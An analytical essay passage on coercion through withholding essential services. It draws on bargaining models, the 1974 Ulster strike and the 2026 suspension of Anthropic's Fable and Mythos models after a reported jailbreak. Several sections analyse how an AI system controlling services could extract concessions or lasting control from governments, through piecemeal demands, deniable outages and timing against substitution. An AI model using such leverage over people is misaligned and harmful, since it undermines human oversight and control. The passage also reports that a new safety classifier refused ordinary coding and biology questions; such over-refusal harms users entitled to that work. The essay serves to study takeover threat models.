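The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that dependence on trade is a source of power. He called this the "influence effect". As the economist Barry Eichengreen explains it, a dominant state can arrange its trade so that disruptions hurt its partners more than itself. Economists ignored the book when it came out, but Eichengreen says its ideas are now reshaping how people understand trade.

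Hirschman's examples included Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours to the east and south-east. He thought such power was latent in ordinary, "harmless" trade between large and small countries, or rich and poor ones, even if no government planned it. Germany had turned towards these neighbours before Hitler took office, because they were all debtors with weak currencies.

Wagner (1988), in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, used bargaining theory to show that needing trade less than the other side doesn't by itself give a side political influence. He accepts that the less dependent side has a bargaining advantage, other things being equal, but it can already use that advantage to get better economic terms. Once the two sides have struck the best economic bargain they can, the stronger side has no unused advantage with which to seek political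 concessions. To get one as well, it has to give up some of its economic gains. The two sides will make that exchange only if both prefer it to a purely economic bargain, and whether they do has nothing to do with how unequal their dependence is or which side is more dependent.

Suppose a city values a payment service at 100 a year, and the company that runs it has bargained the price up to 90. The company would also pay up to 20 to have the city repeal a law. If repeal would cost the city 30, no deal is possible, because the city would want a price cut of at least 30. If repeal would cost the city only 10, a price cut of 15 leaves both sides better off by 5. Now suppose the city values the service at 200 and pays 190. It is much more dependent on the service, but the outcome in each case is the same, because repeal is still worth 20 to the company and still costs the city 30 or 10.

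So influence depends on whether the company wants the repeal more than the city objects to it. Wagner uses algebra to derive a condition close to the one George and Simons drew from studying crises.

His argument is limited by its assumption that there are only two parties, each with complete information about the other, although he expects dependence to matter even less when more parties are involved. He notes that a supplier may have more bargaining power than market prices suggest when customers face an interruption, as they have with oil, especially when someone rations the remaining supply.

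Wagner's result also holds only if the supplier has already turned its advantage into money. He observes that a large state with an optimal tariff (one that extracts as much as possible from its trading partners) has no influence left to use. Many suppliers of essential services extract much less than they could. Water and electricity are cheap compared with what people would lose without them, often because a regulator limits the price. A coercer that can't raise the price, or that doesn't want money, may be able to use its position only by making a political demand. Wagner's argument therefore applies less well to a regulated utility, a trade union or an AI system with aims of its own than to an ordinary company.

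Even where dependence gives a coercer leverage, it can win only limited concessions, because a target will not knowingly give up more than it expects to lose from a cutoff. Japan depended on American oil in 1941, but after the embargo its leaders chose a very risky war over the certain failure of their ambitions in Asia.

### Why stronger coercers ask for more

If the target has more to lose, the coercer has a reason to demand more. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* uses this idea to explain why a coercer's power does not raise the success rate of its threats, and may lower it. In the model, the target owns something valuable and the coercer demands part of it. If the target refuses, they fight a war in which the winner gets all of it and the fighting harms both sides.

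A coercer that knew how much the target would accept would demand that much and always succeed. Greater power would let it demand more but would not make success more likely. The coercer can fail when it is unsure whether the target is tough or weak, where a tough target is one that would suffer less from a war. It can make a safe demand that both kinds would accept, or a larger, risky one that only a weak target would accept.

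The numbers below are illustrative. The disputed item is worth 100, and the coercer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the target is tough.

| | Weaker coercer | Stronger coercer |
|---|---|---|
| Coercer's chance of winning a war | 50% | 55% |
| Cost of war to the coercer | 20 | 10 |
| Cost of war to a tough target | 10 | 20 |
| Cost of war to a weak target | 20 | 40 |
| Safe demand | 60 | 75 |
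| Risky demand | 70 | 95 |
| Expected gain from the risky demand | 58 | 80 |

A target gives in to any demand up to what it expects to lose by fighting. A tough target facing the weaker coercer has an even chance of losing 100, plus war costs of 10, so it expects to lose 60. The weaker coercer expects 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × (50 − 20) = 58 from the risky demand, so it prefers the safe demand of 60, which never fails. The stronger coercer expects 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × (55 − 10) = 80 from the risky demand and a certain 75 from the safe one, so it makes the risky demand, which fails 30 percent of the time.

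In general, the coercer makes the risky demand if the chance that the target is tough is below

(weak target's cost − tough target's cost) ÷ (coercer's cost + weak target's cost)

This threshold is 25 percent for the weaker coercer and 40 percent for the stronger one. It rises with the coercer's power because a stronger coercer loses less in a war and the difference between the two kinds of target widens.

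Sechser's example is the Soviet Union's pressure on Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base, islands in the Gulf of Finland and a new border to protect Leningrad from Germany. He was sure the Finns would not dare to fight. Finland made counteroffers, but he hardly moved from his original demands, and when Finland refused to yield, he invaded. Finland eventually gave up more territory than he had first demanded, but the war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers.

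The same reasoning implies that threats succeed *more* often against targets with a reputation for being tough, because coercers ask them for less. Success rates may therefore reflect how much coercers chose to demand.

Sechser leaves open how well such models fit economic and other non-military pressure. One difference is that a cutoff has no winner who takes the disputed item. But the coercer still has to guess how much the target would bear, and it may be tempted to demand more when the service is more essential. A powerful coercer can thus depart from George's first method and demand what matters most to the target.

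### The power workers of 1974

A strike in Northern Ireland provides a test case in which no great power made the threat. In March 1972, the British government had abolished the region's parliament, which unionists dominated. Unionists, most of them Protestant, want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, while nationalists, most of them Catholic, want a united Ireland. According to History Ireland's *Sunningdale and the 1974 Ulster Workers' Council strike*, the British government wanted the two sides to share power instead, with some cooperation with the Republic of Ireland. The Sunningdale Agreement of December 1973 set out terms for this, including a Council of Ireland. The new government, the Executive, took office in January 1974. In the general election the next month, unionist opponents of the agreement won 11 of Northern Ireland's 12 seats in the British parliament, according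 to The Irish News.

The Ulster Workers' Council, a group of Protestant trade unionists, called a strike to destroy the agreement and force new elections to Northern Ireland's Assembly. The strike began on 15 May. According to The Irish News, power cuts started that morning, and several large factories had closed for lack of electricity by lunchtime. A deal between the strikers and the electricity service prevented a total shutdown of the power station at Ballylumford. *Northern Ireland facing chaos*, a newspaper article from the first weekend, reported that supply was about half of what the region needed and that only one of its five power stations was still running.

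The Executive fell on 28 May. Responsibility for governing Northern Ireland then went back to London (Melaugh, *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*). The strikers had ended power-sharing in two weeks, although they had not demanded direct rule by London.

The strikers almost certainly cared more than the British government did. They believed that Northern Ireland's place in the United Kingdom was at stake. London preferred power-sharing but could return to direct rule, which it had introduced in 1972, if the Executive fell, so its D in the inequality was fairly small.

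Prime Minister Harold Wilson gave the strikers little reason to think otherwise. In a broadcast on 25 May he promised to see the crisis through with the Assembly but announced no new measures, The Irish News (1974) reported. The newspaper also quotes his bitter remarks about the burden Northern Ireland placed on "British parents" and "British taxpayers". Many Protestants took the speech as an insult to their whole community. Workers' Liberty's *When Protestant workers smashed power-sharing* (2014) describes them pinning little sponges to their lapels in protest. Wilson seemed weary even as he promised to stand firm, and the speech probably made his opponents more determined.

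The nationalist ministers in the Executive were not so detached, because they had a great deal to lose. All six signed a letter saying that they would resign on the Monday morning unless London acted against the strikers. But they had no troops of their own, so their determination mattered only to the extent that they could get Wilson to share it. What mattered was how motivated the strikers were compared with the government that might have broken the strike.

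Wilson did act on that Monday, 27 May, when the army took over fuel supplies. Workers' Liberty reports that in the first few hours less oil moved than under the strikers' own plan. Electricity was harder to take over, because soldiers could not easily replace people who knew how a particular power station worked. The workers at Ballylumford walked out and left the plant to its technical staff. If the technical staff had left too, the government would have had great difficulty keeping the power on.

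Lack of skill only partly explains why London did not run the power stations itself. The Ministry of Defence wanted to limit the number of troops in Northern Ireland, and it discouraged requests for the reinforcements needed to suppress the strike. It stressed the unreliability of the police and treated a catastrophe as inevitable. A government that cared more about the Executive might have overruled the ministry or trained specialists in advance, so it is hard to tell how far London was unable to act and how far it was unwilling.

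The strike supports George and Simons's condition, but other factors also helped it succeed. Loyalist paramilitary groups backed it, so the strikers benefited from fear of violence as well as from the power cuts. Melaugh notes that most similar stoppages, both earlier and later, failed or achieved little. Northern Ireland presumably needed electricity just as much during those stoppages, so dependence alone was not enough. He attributes the 1974 success mainly to the leaders' ability to draw on deep alienation among Protestants, but he also mentions support from workers in power generation and petrol distribution, and a "shambolic" British response. Since the strikers had both strong feeling behind them and control of the power supply, we cannot tell from this case how much each contributed.

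### Bargaining between humans and AI

London could not replace the people who kept the power on. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a mathematical model of this kind of dependence between humans and AI to examine the hope that they will stay on good terms because they need each other.

Mohseni distinguishes how well off each side would be if the other did not exist from its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal. Bargaining guarantees each side no more than its disagreement point. If AI systems could harm people or take resources from them, the human disagreement point would be lower than human welfare before AI. People might then accept a peaceful deal that left them worse off than if AI had never existed.

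In the model, humans and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Four quantities do most of the work.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | the AI's independence, or the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human labour, institutions and infrastructure |
| h | the share of resources that humans need to be as well off as before AI |
| γ | the cost of conflict to the AI, as a fraction of the most it could produce |
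| δ | the cost of conflict to humans, as a fraction of their welfare before AI |

An AI that cares nothing for people has no reason to pay them more than their cooperation is worth to it, which is 1 − θ of its output, plus whatever damage it avoids by reaching a deal. Humans can therefore stay above their old level of welfare only if

h < 1 − θ + γ

Suppose humans need a fifth of all resources (h = 0.2) and can do the AI no damage (γ = 0). If θ is 0.7, human cooperation is worth 0.3, which leaves room for a deal that benefits both sides. If θ rises to 0.9, cooperation is worth only 0.1, and no such deal exists. If humans could also destroy 15 percent of the AI's output, the right-hand side would be 0.25 and they could again get what they need, although the AI would be better off without them. But because γ is a fraction of the AI's output, it would fall to 0.015 if the AI became ten times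 as productive and humans could still do only the same amount of damage. Their leverage would then again be too small.

Mohseni's main result is that people without enough leverage, either from the AI's dependence on them or from damage they can threaten, stay as well off as before only if the AI is sufficiently aligned with them. In the model, being aligned with people means giving weight to their welfare.

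Meeting the inequality does not guarantee a good outcome. An AI with strong bargaining power can push humans down towards their disagreement point even while it still needs them, and a larger δ makes that point worse. Mohseni also shows that groups have leverage when they control something the AI cannot get elsewhere. If several identical groups can each supply the same input, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement payoff. The Ulster strikers had leverage because London had no other workforce to turn to.

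Mohseni explicitly assumes that as AI systems become more capable, they become more independent, conflict harms them relatively less and humans relatively more, and their bargaining power grows. People might instead keep finding new tasks that AI systems need them for, in which case θ might never get close to 1. Most of the paper's results also treat all humans as one party and all AI systems as another. Mohseni accepts that an AI that could get what it wanted without touching anything people have would leave them no worse off if talks failed, but replies that an AI could harm people without starting a war, by outbidding them for land and energy.

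The model helps judge whether a threat is credible. An AI system that ran a power grid but still needed people to make its chips would suffer badly if all cooperation stopped, so a government would have reason to doubt that the system would cut off power. The government would have less reason for doubt as θ rose.

The model is less useful for judging asymmetry of motivation. Both sides want more of the same resources, and the model has no separate issue, such as a law or an election, that one side might care about more. Mohseni also warns that any comparison of the AI's payoff with the human one depends on the units chosen for each. George's definition partly avoids this problem, because an observer can compare the losses and risks each side accepts. If an AI system demanded something that people would bear almost any loss to keep, the system's independence would not make them want to keep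 it any less.

### Small demands and demands for control

A government that yields to a demand for lasting control gives up a vital interest and its means of protecting the others. Suppose it values what it would give up at 200, twice the 100 it would lose in total from a cutoff. It should then refuse even if it is certain that the coercer will carry out the threat. Making the threat more credible would not help the coercer, who would need to threaten far more damage or demand less.

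Reducing the demand can change the target's decision. In the worked example from the first section, the target expected to lose 80 by refusing and 85 by yielding, so it refused. If the coercer cuts D from 40 to 30, the target expects to lose 30 + 15 + 0.5 × 60 = 75 by yielding, so it yields. The coercer could get the same result by keeping its original demand and adding an inducement worth 10 to the target.

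But if the coercer asks for less, the target may wonder whether it would really stop a service over so small a matter. If p falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the target's expected loss from refusing is only 70, and it holds out again. A small demand therefore works best when it asks little of the target but is still plainly important to the coercer, as in George's first method.

### Can a series of small demands avoid the problem?

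A coercer that wants control might try to get it in pieces. Suppose it divides the demand worth 200 into eight demands worth 25 each. A target that considers each demand separately expects to lose 40 by yielding (25 from the concession and 15 from loss of face) and 80 by refusing, so it yields. After eight such demands it has conceded the full 200, which it would have refused to give up all at once.

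When the first demand arrives, a target that sees the pattern also considers the other seven, which are worth 175 to it. Even ignoring any further loss of face, it should yield only if 40 + q × 175 is less than 80, so it must put the chance of the remaining demands, q, below about 23 percent. Dividing the demand moves most of the target's loss from D to q × R but does not remove it.

A two-round version of Sechser's model gives a more precise reason for resisting early. A weak target that gives in to a risky demand reveals its weakness, and the next demand will be larger. In the table above, a weak target facing the weaker coercer would accept a demand of up to 70 if it expected no other. With an even chance of a second dispute of equal value, it would accept only up to 65. Refusing would let it pass for a tough target and reduce the second demand from 70 to 60, and an even chance of saving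 10 is worth 5 in the first dispute.

This reasoning applies only to demands that a tough target would refuse. If a demand is so small that any target would accept it, the coercer learns nothing from its acceptance about how much more the target would bear. A patient coercer could keep its demands that small, but each one would gain it little, warn the target again, and give the target more time to find substitutes.

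Targets sometimes recognise what is happening. During the talks of 1939, Soviet negotiators kept pointing at a map and asking the Finns whether they would perhaps give up this island. The Finns understood at once that the Russians were testing how far they could go, and refused. Hitler's limited demands between 1936 and 1939, however, worked several times before Britain and France decided to resist. The two cases suggest that a series of limited demands works sometimes but not always, though they don't establish how often.

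The kind of concession also matters. A payment leaves the target poorer but otherwise able to refuse next time, while giving up authority, access or a rival supplier weakens its position for every later demand. Mohseni analyses a similar problem over two periods. People can halt the transition to more capable and independent AI after the first period, and they do so if they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off, even when a different division would have made both sides better off than halting. A binding promise by the AI about the later terms would prevent this waste, but people may doubt that they could enforce it on a party that was growing stronger.

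By the same logic, a target has good reason to fight over a first demand that is trivial in itself. The danger is greatest when the demands do not look like a series. A controller of automated services could ask for a longer contract, then wider access to data, then an exemption from a rule, and each request might pass for ordinary business. Officials who judged each one on its merits might grant them all, especially if different departments handled them.

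## Clear demands and clear terms of settlement

The target of an open threat must understand what it has to do to avoid the harm, whereas officials who grant a request that looks like ordinary business may never realise that anyone is pressuring them. George and Simons list two easily confused conditions that bear on the target's understanding, a clear objective and clear terms of settlement.

### Why a clear demand may not be enough

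A coercer can make a clear demand without making the terms of settlement clear. Those terms include the exact steps that will end the crisis and how each side can check that the other has taken them. For example, "Leave the valley" is a clear demand, but it doesn't specify whether supplies will resume when the troops start to withdraw or when the last of them has gone, or who will confirm that they have left.

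A clear objective helps the coercer choose among its options, and consistent demands help convince the opponent that the coercer is serious. According to George and Simons, the United States had neither in Vietnam in 1965. President Johnson's administration used military action to send messages to several audiences at once, and its other aims kept obscuring what it wanted from North Vietnam. President Reagan never set and enforced a clear policy on Nicaragua, so his officials fought over the purpose of the pressure and how to apply it. In both cases, the confusion left little room for productive bargaining.

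Neither case proves that a clear demand would have worked. North Vietnam had so much at stake that it would probably have refused however clearly Johnson had stated his demands. Japan in 1941 and Iraq in 1990 both refused clear demands.

In Laos, Kennedy did more than make a clear demand. He agreed in advance to some of the arrangements for a neutral Laos, and later agreed to take part in an international conference on the rest if a ceasefire took effect first. He also assured the Soviet Union that he would withdraw the American military mission and send all aid through an international body if the communist governments did the same. Matching steps like these make it easier to tell whether each side is doing its part.

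But Kennedy made progress with these terms only after he increased the American commitment. His first hints that he would settle for a neutral Laos encouraged the communist side, which rejected the proposal and began a major offensive.

Exact terms help protect the target from a coercer that later interprets the agreement more broadly or makes new demands, and they help protect the coercer from a target that complies only in part. As the January 1991 deadline approached, the Bush administration worried that Saddam Hussein would announce a partial or conditional withdrawal from Kuwait, which might weaken the pressure on him while he kept some of his gains. Journalists called this the administration's "nightmare scenario", and officials made detailed plans for it.

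### What a threatened cutoff has to make clear

When the threat is to withhold a service, the target needs to know four things before it can sensibly comply.

| What the target needs | How a cutoff can fail to provide it |
|---|---|
| an identifiable sender | the outage looks like a fault, or several groups claim to have caused it |
| one voice | different officials or systems make different demands |
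| a demand it is able to meet | the demand is impossible, or reaches people with no power to grant it |
| a test of compliance | nobody has explained what would be enough, or who decides |

If a coercer cuts off an essential service without sending a message, the cutoff may do a good deal of harm before the target suspects that it has an opponent. Essential services sometimes fail on their own, whereas bombing rarely leaves any doubt that someone meant to do harm. If a hospital's records system stops, the staff will call an engineer, and nobody will consider a concession while the engineer is looking for a fault.

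Even when the target knows who the sender is, the sender's officials can send conflicting signals. In the summer of 1941, President Roosevelt was avoiding a full oil embargo on Japan because he thought it might provoke an attack. Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, then refused the Japanese the licences they needed to buy American oil, contrary to a decision that Roosevelt had communicated only loosely. Roosevelt let the refusal stand. George and Simons think that skilful control of the oil supply might have provided useful bargaining leverage, but that Acheson, a mid-level official, turned it into a harsh punishment.

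This problem would be harder for a city that lost its payment network, telephone service and hospital software on the same morning. The city might not know whether one party controlled all three, or whether meeting one party's demands would restore any service other than that party's own.

Modest doubts on each point can add up to a refusal. Once a cutoff has begun, the target no longer has to guess whether the coercer will act, but it does have to guess whether complying will restore the service. If c is the chance that it will, the target yields if

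c × L > D + F + q × R

In the first section's illustrative example, the target has a loss of 100 still to come, the concession is worth 40 and the loss of face 15. If the target fears no further demands, it loses 55 by yielding, whether or not the service returns. Suppose it is 80 percent sure that the outage is deliberate, 80 percent sure that it has understood the demand, and 80 percent sure that the coercer will accept its response as compliance. If these doubts are independent, c is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Yielding would then save the target 51 on average, which is less than 55, so it holds out. If it were 90 percent sure of each, c would be about 0.73 and it would give in.

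### The ambiguous outage

A coercer may want the outage to look like a fault, because a target that can't tell who is responsible can't easily retaliate, and other governments have no one to condemn. Libya's covert support for terrorist groups in the 1980s gave it some protection of this kind. George and Simons observe that covert sponsorship makes it hard for the other side to define what was done and assign political responsibility.

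A coercer that hides its part in an outage can't say what would end it. The target might guess, but it could guess wrongly and make a concession to someone else. The target might also, for unrelated reasons, change the policy the coercer dislikes, and the coercer would not know whether its pressure had worked. An unexplained outage can still weaken an opponent or distract it at a bad moment, but this is closer to brute force than to coercion.

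Some coercers will hint at a demand so that they can deny having made it. A supplier might blame an interruption in service on technical problems and, in the same conversation, mention a contract it would like to renew. The customer may take the hint, but a hint vague enough to deny is also easy to miss, and it is a poor way to settle details such as how large a concession would be enough.

A private demand is clearer than a public one because the sender can tell the target everything it needs to know without informing the public. This secrecy may suit both sides if the target means to give in. But the target can publish the demand, or retaliate without explaining why. The sender may also have to prove that it controls the service, since anyone can claim credit for an outage, and the proof could help investigators identify the sender.

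A coercer can't make its demand fully clear and keep the full protection of anonymity. It needs to reveal less if the demand is simple and the target already suspects who is behind the outage. If the demand is complicated, the two sides have to exchange questions and answers, and each exchange makes it harder for the coercer to stay anonymous.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, customers of the American AI company Anthropic lost access to two of its models overnight because of a government export-control order. The order was addressed to the supplier and did not threaten users. Nobody demanded anything of the customers, so they could not have restored the service by complying. The episode therefore can't show whether people would give in to a threat to withhold a service, but it does show that much about the terms for ending a cutoff can remain unclear even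 when everyone knows who ordered it.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary about it on 11 June. The government's demands took several forms over the following days.

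| Date | Speaker | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, before the letter | administration officials | fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models |
| 12 June, by letter | Howard Lutnick, Commerce Secretary | get a licence before giving any foreign national access |
| 13 June, on social media | David Sacks, an adviser to the administration | fix the jailbreak, and the controls can go |
| the following days, according to press reports | unnamed officials | build safeguards that nobody can bypass |

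The administration and Anthropic disagree even about their first conversations. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an official as saying the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying in vain to get the company to withdraw its latest model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

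Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model abroad or to any foreign person, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The restrictions would last "until further notice". News Times reported in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and explained how to apply for a licence, but did not say why the restrictions were necessary.

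Lutnick cited two provisions as legal authority. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), one allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other concerns exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

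The letter therefore stated what Anthropic must not do much more clearly than what would satisfy the government. The public knew even less, because the government had not published the order or its reasons, as Just Security noted. The text came out only when Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Two days later, four members of Congress asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to withdraw the requirement, who in the administration would decide, and whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem first (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

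### Why everyone lost access

The order restricted foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended both models for all users, including Americans. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

Withholding a service is a difficult way to send a message if the controller can't separate the people it means to affect from everybody else. Those people then have less reason to think the cutoff concerns them, and many others gain a grievance.

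Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable a short greeting about once a minute that evening. His access ended at 9:59 p.m. The script showed when the model stopped answering but not why. Willison knew the reason because Anthropic had already published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Without that statement, many customers might have assumed there was a fault and waited for the company to repair it.

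### How users and governments reacted

Customers and foreign governments had no demand to consider, so they responded in other ways. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's legal powers. In *Dependence Day?* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council called the order a significant step towards making it normal to cut off access to foreign services, and proposed ways to increase Europe's digital autonomy.

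The European Commission warned that such measures must "not be discriminatory", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Some European researchers wanted massive joint investment in European AI, while others thought that Europe couldn't compete and should secure its access through contracts and trade policy.

These responses suggest that people who lose a service and have nothing to concede will look for legal protection and other suppliers. But targets might well do the same after a clear demand, and the episode offers no such case for comparison. Customers also had little time to become dependent on Fable, which was available for only four days, and they could still use Anthropic's older models. They were under far less pressure than people in a city without electricity would be.

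### What ended it

Anthropic was closer to being a target. The government had made a demand of it and backed the order with penalties, though keeping the models away from foreigners was also an aim in itself. Senior technical staff went to Washington within two days, but by 16 June the talks were at an impasse.

The reported demand for safeguards that nobody can bypass may help explain why. Herrera and Nolan write that many security experts consider all current AI models vulnerable to some form of jailbreak and know of no technical fix. If the press reports were accurate, the government was asking for something no company could supply. Tom's Hardware reported that Sacks, by contrast, had spoken of fixing a particular jailbreak and said that "the ball is in Anthropic's court".

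Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller automated system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. According to Anthropic, it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. A company can meet a demand to block a specific technique, and an outsider can check compliance by trying the technique many times and counting how often it is blocked.

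On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees, but left the controls on Fable in place. He cited the company's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns.

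The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. Anthropic also promised the government early access to some future models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these promises continued earlier cooperation. The order of events suggests that the classifier and the promises persuaded the government, but neither side published a list of conditions, so it is impossible to tell which of these the government required.

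The settlement left some users worse off because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints that Fable had become worse at coding and refused basic questions about biology.

Officials continued to give different accounts of what prompted the order. Sacks had traced it to a jailbreak that a trusted partner reported. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own risk evaluation (S&P Global, 2026). Both accounts could be true, since a report can prompt an evaluation. But a company trying to avoid another order would want to know whether to worry more about competitors' complaints or the government's tests.

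### Would AI systems state their demands better?

An AI system that controlled a service could avoid some of these failings. It could send every official the same text at the same time, define its terms, and answer thousands of questions consistently. If the demand concerned something it could observe, such as a payment, it could also monitor compliance continuously.

In Vietnam and Nicaragua, however, the main problem was conflicting aims, not poorly worded demands. An AI system with one stable aim would have an advantage here. Several systems with different owners, or copies of one system with different instructions, might make demands as contradictory as any government's.

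The identity of the sender would probably be a greater problem. Lutnick's letter came from a known office, and a US official confirmed within a day that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). No office could vouch in the same way for a demand that appeared to come from an AI system acting on its own. The target would have to consider whether the demand was a hoax, a malfunction, or the work of a person using the system as cover. If officials decided that the system was broken, they would try to repair it or switch it off. A well-written demand might strengthen their suspicion that someone else had written it.

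The target would also have little idea how an AI system interprets an agreement. Diplomats can study a government's long record of keeping and breaking its word, but an AI system would have no such record. AI systems may be better than governments at drafting demands and worse at convincing people that the demands are genuine, but this is only a guess, because George and Simons's cases offer no guidance on an opponent without a record.

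### Can a demand for lasting control have clear terms?

A government can never finish complying with a demand for lasting obedience, whereas the Soviet Union could finish removing its missiles from Cuba. The coercer can specify the first step exactly, for instance that parliament must transfer a certain power by a certain date. It can't specify the last step, because the purpose of having control is to decide later what to do with it. The coercer therefore has to keep judging, indefinitely, whether the government has complied.

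Greater precision might even hurt the coercer. George and Simons note that exact terms would not help with an extreme demand like the one Reagan made of Nicaragua, because the terms threatened the Sandinistas' interests more than the punishment did. If the demand is vague, a government may hope that complying would harm it less than a cutoff, and keep talking. A precise demand removes that hope, which gives a coercer seeking control another reason to be vague or to ask for control one piece at a time.

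The June settlement left the government with a mild form of open-ended authority. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", and Anthropic's promise of early access had no stated end. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The government kept the power to order another interruption after this one ended on 30 June.

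Businesses have continuing obligations to governments, many of which are clear because laws define them. A company that thinks an official has gone too far can go to court, as Legion LegalTech did. Someone who took control of a government by threatening its electricity supply would be hard to bring before any court, so limits in the agreement would depend on that person's promise to respect them. A coercer could instead ask for authority over one service for two years, with an outside body to settle disputes. The target could check whether the coercer was keeping to those terms, but the coercer would get much less than lasting control.

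## Urgency and the time a target needs to find substitutes

A target may understand exactly what the coercer wants and still see no reason to hurry. George and Simons therefore count a sense of urgency, the target's belief that it must respond soon, among their four most significant conditions. Losing an essential service can quickly create that belief, but it also drives the target to look for substitutes, and the coercer's leverage shrinks as the target finds them.

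### How coercers create urgency

Besides setting a deadline, a coercer can create urgency by putting forces on alert or deploying them while telling the target that time is running out. George and Simons think a coercer can convey urgency more easily when it actually feels it, as Kennedy did late in the Cuban crisis. Over Laos, he relied on coordinated talks with India, Britain, the Soviet Union and America's allies in Southeast Asia. The talks apparently convinced Soviet leaders that the situation was urgent and helped persuade China to accept a ceasefire.

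A deadline doesn't always create urgency. At first, 15 January 1991 was only the date after which the coalition might attack Iraq. As the date approached, it came to look like a real deadline, but George and Simons can't tell whether Saddam Hussein ever saw it that way.

Time pressure also has disadvantages for the coercer. Kennedy slowed events during the Cuban missile crisis to give diplomacy a chance. If a deadline passes without compliance, the coercer must carry out the threat or look weak. Some targets have also answered an ultimatum by going to war.

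George and Simons doubt that success requires an ultimatum, but their cases can't settle the question, partly because their definition allows only an open or tacit ultimatum to convey urgency. The milder pressure on Libya and Nicaragua might have tested this, but its results were too ambiguous. Their doubt seems justified for cutoffs, at least, because losing a service can put a target under time pressure even without a deadline.

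### Urgency without a deadline

The American oil embargo of 1941 had no deadline, but Japan's leaders set their own. They decided to go to war by early December unless the United States softened its demands.

Withholding essential services can create the same pressure much faster. A hospital with a generator may lose little in the first hours of a power cut and a great deal once the fuel runs out. Shops that can't take card payments can accept cash until their customers have none left. Once stocks and backups are gone, losses grow by the hour, and officials who would otherwise have negotiated for a month may have to decide the same day. The coercer doesn't have to set a deadline, so it doesn't risk its reputation by failing to enforce one.

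But the target will also look for alternatives. George describes a strategy he calls a "test of capabilities", in which a defender tries to overcome a challenge through hard work, skill and improvisation instead of making threats of its own. Both his examples are successful responses to blockades. Western governments supplied Berlin by air after the Soviet blockade of 1948, and the United States helped defeat the Chinese artillery blockade of the islands of Quemoy and Matsu in 1958. If the defender copes, the opponent must choose between risky escalation and accepting failure.

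### What determines substitution time

A replacement for a withdrawn service can be slower, dearer or worse than the original, as long as the target can live with it. Four things largely determine the substitution time, or how long the target needs to arrange such a replacement:

- spare capacity, such as a second power line or staff who can take extra shifts
- rival suppliers who are willing and able to take on a new customer
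- stocks, which postpone the loss while the target looks for something else
- people who can still do the work by hand

The target can also get by with less of the service, which reduces the amount it has to replace.

The first section's illustrative example shows how quickly leverage can shrink. The target loses 10 units on the first day, and the daily loss falls evenly to zero over 20 days, for a total loss L of 100. If T is the substitution time and t is the number of days since the cutoff began, the loss still to come is

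L × (1 − t/T)²

| Days since the cutoff began | Daily loss | Loss still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 56 |
| 10 | 5 | 25 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 6 |

Halfway through the time the target needs to find substitutes, the coercer has lost three-quarters of its leverage, because both the target's daily loss and the number of days left have halved.

Suppose the coercer makes the smaller demand from the earlier example, so that the target loses 75 by yielding, including loss of face and the risk of further demands. If the target is sure that yielding will restore the service, it gives in on the first day to avoid a loss of 100. After three days it would lose only another 72 by holding out, so it holds out. It ignores what it has already lost, because yielding can't recover it. The coercer therefore has less than three days to make the target yield.

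Advance warning has a similar effect. If the target uses five days' notice to prepare, and adapts as fast as it would during a cutoff, it faces a loss of 56 instead of 100. A five-day stock would help it just as much. The coercer therefore has to give the target enough time to comply but not enough to find substitutes.

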